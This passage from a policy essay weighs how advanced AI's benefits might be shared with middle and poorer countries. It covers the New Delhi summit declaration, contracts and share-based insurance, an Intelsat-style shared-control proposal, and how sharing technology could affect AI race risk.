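It also fails if competition ends. If automated research let one company pull far ahead, that company could charge customers nearly as much as they gained from using its AI. A company might also stop selling its best model and use it to enter other industries. For example, a laboratory whose AI could design medicines might earn more by selling the medicines than by renting the AI to drug companies in Switzerland.

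The other resources could lose their value too. If AI could design robots that build and staff new factories in Texas, Germany's existing factories would matter much less. If *f* fell to 20% while AI companies kept half the value, other countries would get only 10%. These changes are most likely if AI speeds up its own progress, so trade would spread the gains least in that scenario, which is also when middle powers would most need a share of them.

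Countries that export cheap labour are in a worse position because AI competes with what they sell. A call centre in Manila may pay very little for AI and still close, because its American customers can buy the same AI. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could also make it harder for poorer countries to grow rich through manufacturing. Even if a country gained overall, the owners of firms could get richer while their former employees got nothing.

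### The New Delhi declaration

The broadest official statement on sharing AI is the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed it, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The countries included the United States, China, Britain and Russia. A report on the Chinese portal Sina put the number of endorsements at 91 by June. The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* called the outcome a diplomatic victory for India, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris.

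The India AI Impact Summit declaration's main commitment on access concerns a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to the basic resources for AI and support for local innovation. The Indian Express reported that signatories had agreed to the charter, but the text in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) says only that they "take note of" it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". The paragraph on the charter includes no sum of money, number of chips or deadline, so a government could honour it without taking any action.

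Other results were more practical. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) lists a shared collection of testing tools, a network of scientific institutions and guidance on retraining workers. A separate platform would help countries copy successful uses of AI. Rwanda endorsed the declaration, and its health ministry, for example, could save months by adapting a system that already works in India. Sharing such knowledge costs little and helps the countries that receive it, but it doesn't give Rwanda a share in AI companies' income or a say in what they build.

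Since then, the United States has restricted access. The June order on Anthropic's models and the November licence rule for chips both affected countries that had endorsed the declaration, such as Brazil and Singapore. Neither measure broke a promise, because the United States hadn't made one. The charter's success would be easier to judge if its supporters published how much computing time poorer countries had received through it.

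### Why anyone would keep the promise later

A powerful state will probably keep a costly promise only while breaking it would cost more. If the United States owed other countries $50bn a year and would lose $200bn in trade by stopping payment, it would have good reason to pay. If AI then let it make most of what it used to import, cutting that loss to $20bn, it would save money by stopping. AGI could increase the sums owed while reducing the cost of default.

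Signing a contract early helps because nobody yet knows who will win, and a company that may lose has some reason to want the winner to share. A court could enforce the contract against a company that changed its mind, but it couldn't do much about a new American law that forbade the payments. The contract also needs to give a third party the right to sue, or the company and its chosen charity could quietly agree to weaken it.

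Shares are somewhat safer, because a foreign owner doesn't have to wait for the company to give money away. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a non-profit bonds that would turn into shares if the company earned a windfall. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends abroad. These shares would work as insurance, because they would gain value if AI companies took over more of the economy. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* also considers investment as a way to govern the technology, and acknowledges that any such structure will fall short on some goals.

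But the insurance would be expensive. If AI cut Canada's income by 10%, the country would need about $230bn a year to make up the loss, or 4.6% of the profits of a company that made $5tn a year in profit. Norway, whose oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, can afford to hedge this way, but Ethiopia can't. Shareholders' rights also depend on the law of the company's home country. Western governments froze about $300bn of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, and the United States could freeze an ally's shares in a serious dispute.

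Shared control, as in Forethought's project, would protect other countries best if it worked, because they could stop the AI instead of suing over the proceeds, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Forethought thinks the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and that allies could threaten to withhold chip equipment if it refused. But an administration that expected superintelligence soon might decide that a few billion more from allies wasn't worth accepting kill switches on its own data centres. Forethought replies that allies would then be more desperate and their threats more believable.

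The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The American company Comsat initially held 61% of Intelsat, but its share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the system more. So the United States has accepted a shrinking share of an important technology before. But an international telephone network is useful only if other countries take part, whereas a superintelligence could be useful to its owner without them.

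Middle powers could reduce the risk by taking their benefits early and in instalments. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country which plans around promised benefits can become more vulnerable if the supplier withdraws them. South Korea, for instance, might agree to limit its frontier AI programme for one year in return for shares and access delivered that year. It would keep its engineers employed so that it could resume work if the deliveries stopped. That protection would weaken if South Korea fell too far behind to catch up, so the first instalments should be as large as possible.

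### When sharing conflicts with safety

Sharing the benefits of AI can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the leader shares. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race where teams know each other's capabilities, a leader whose capability is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival's runs a 70% risk of disaster. A believable promise of income would make losing less painful for the rival, and if it halved the rival's hostility, the risk would fall to 40%. If the leader instead shared technology that halved its lead, the risk would rise to 85%.

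Dennis and colleagues raise the same concern about technology, and add the danger of misuse. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can watch for attempts to design a weapon and cut off the user, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A government that wants independence prefers the weights for the same reason, because the supplier could also cut off its access to a hosted model.

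Chips are somewhere in between. A cloud company can check whether a customer is training a very large model, and future chips might let inspectors check this on machines a country owns. Both methods let outsiders see what the country is doing. South Korea might accept that in return for enough chips, particularly if inspectors also checked American data centres.

Narrow tools raise fewer problems. A model that reads chest X-rays is little help to someone building a weapon, so a rich country can usually give it away, including its weights. A cybersecurity model is much harder to share because thieves could use it too. If a Kenyan bank needed one, the supplier could run the model on the bank's software and send back fixes, which would protect the bank without giving anyone there control of the model.
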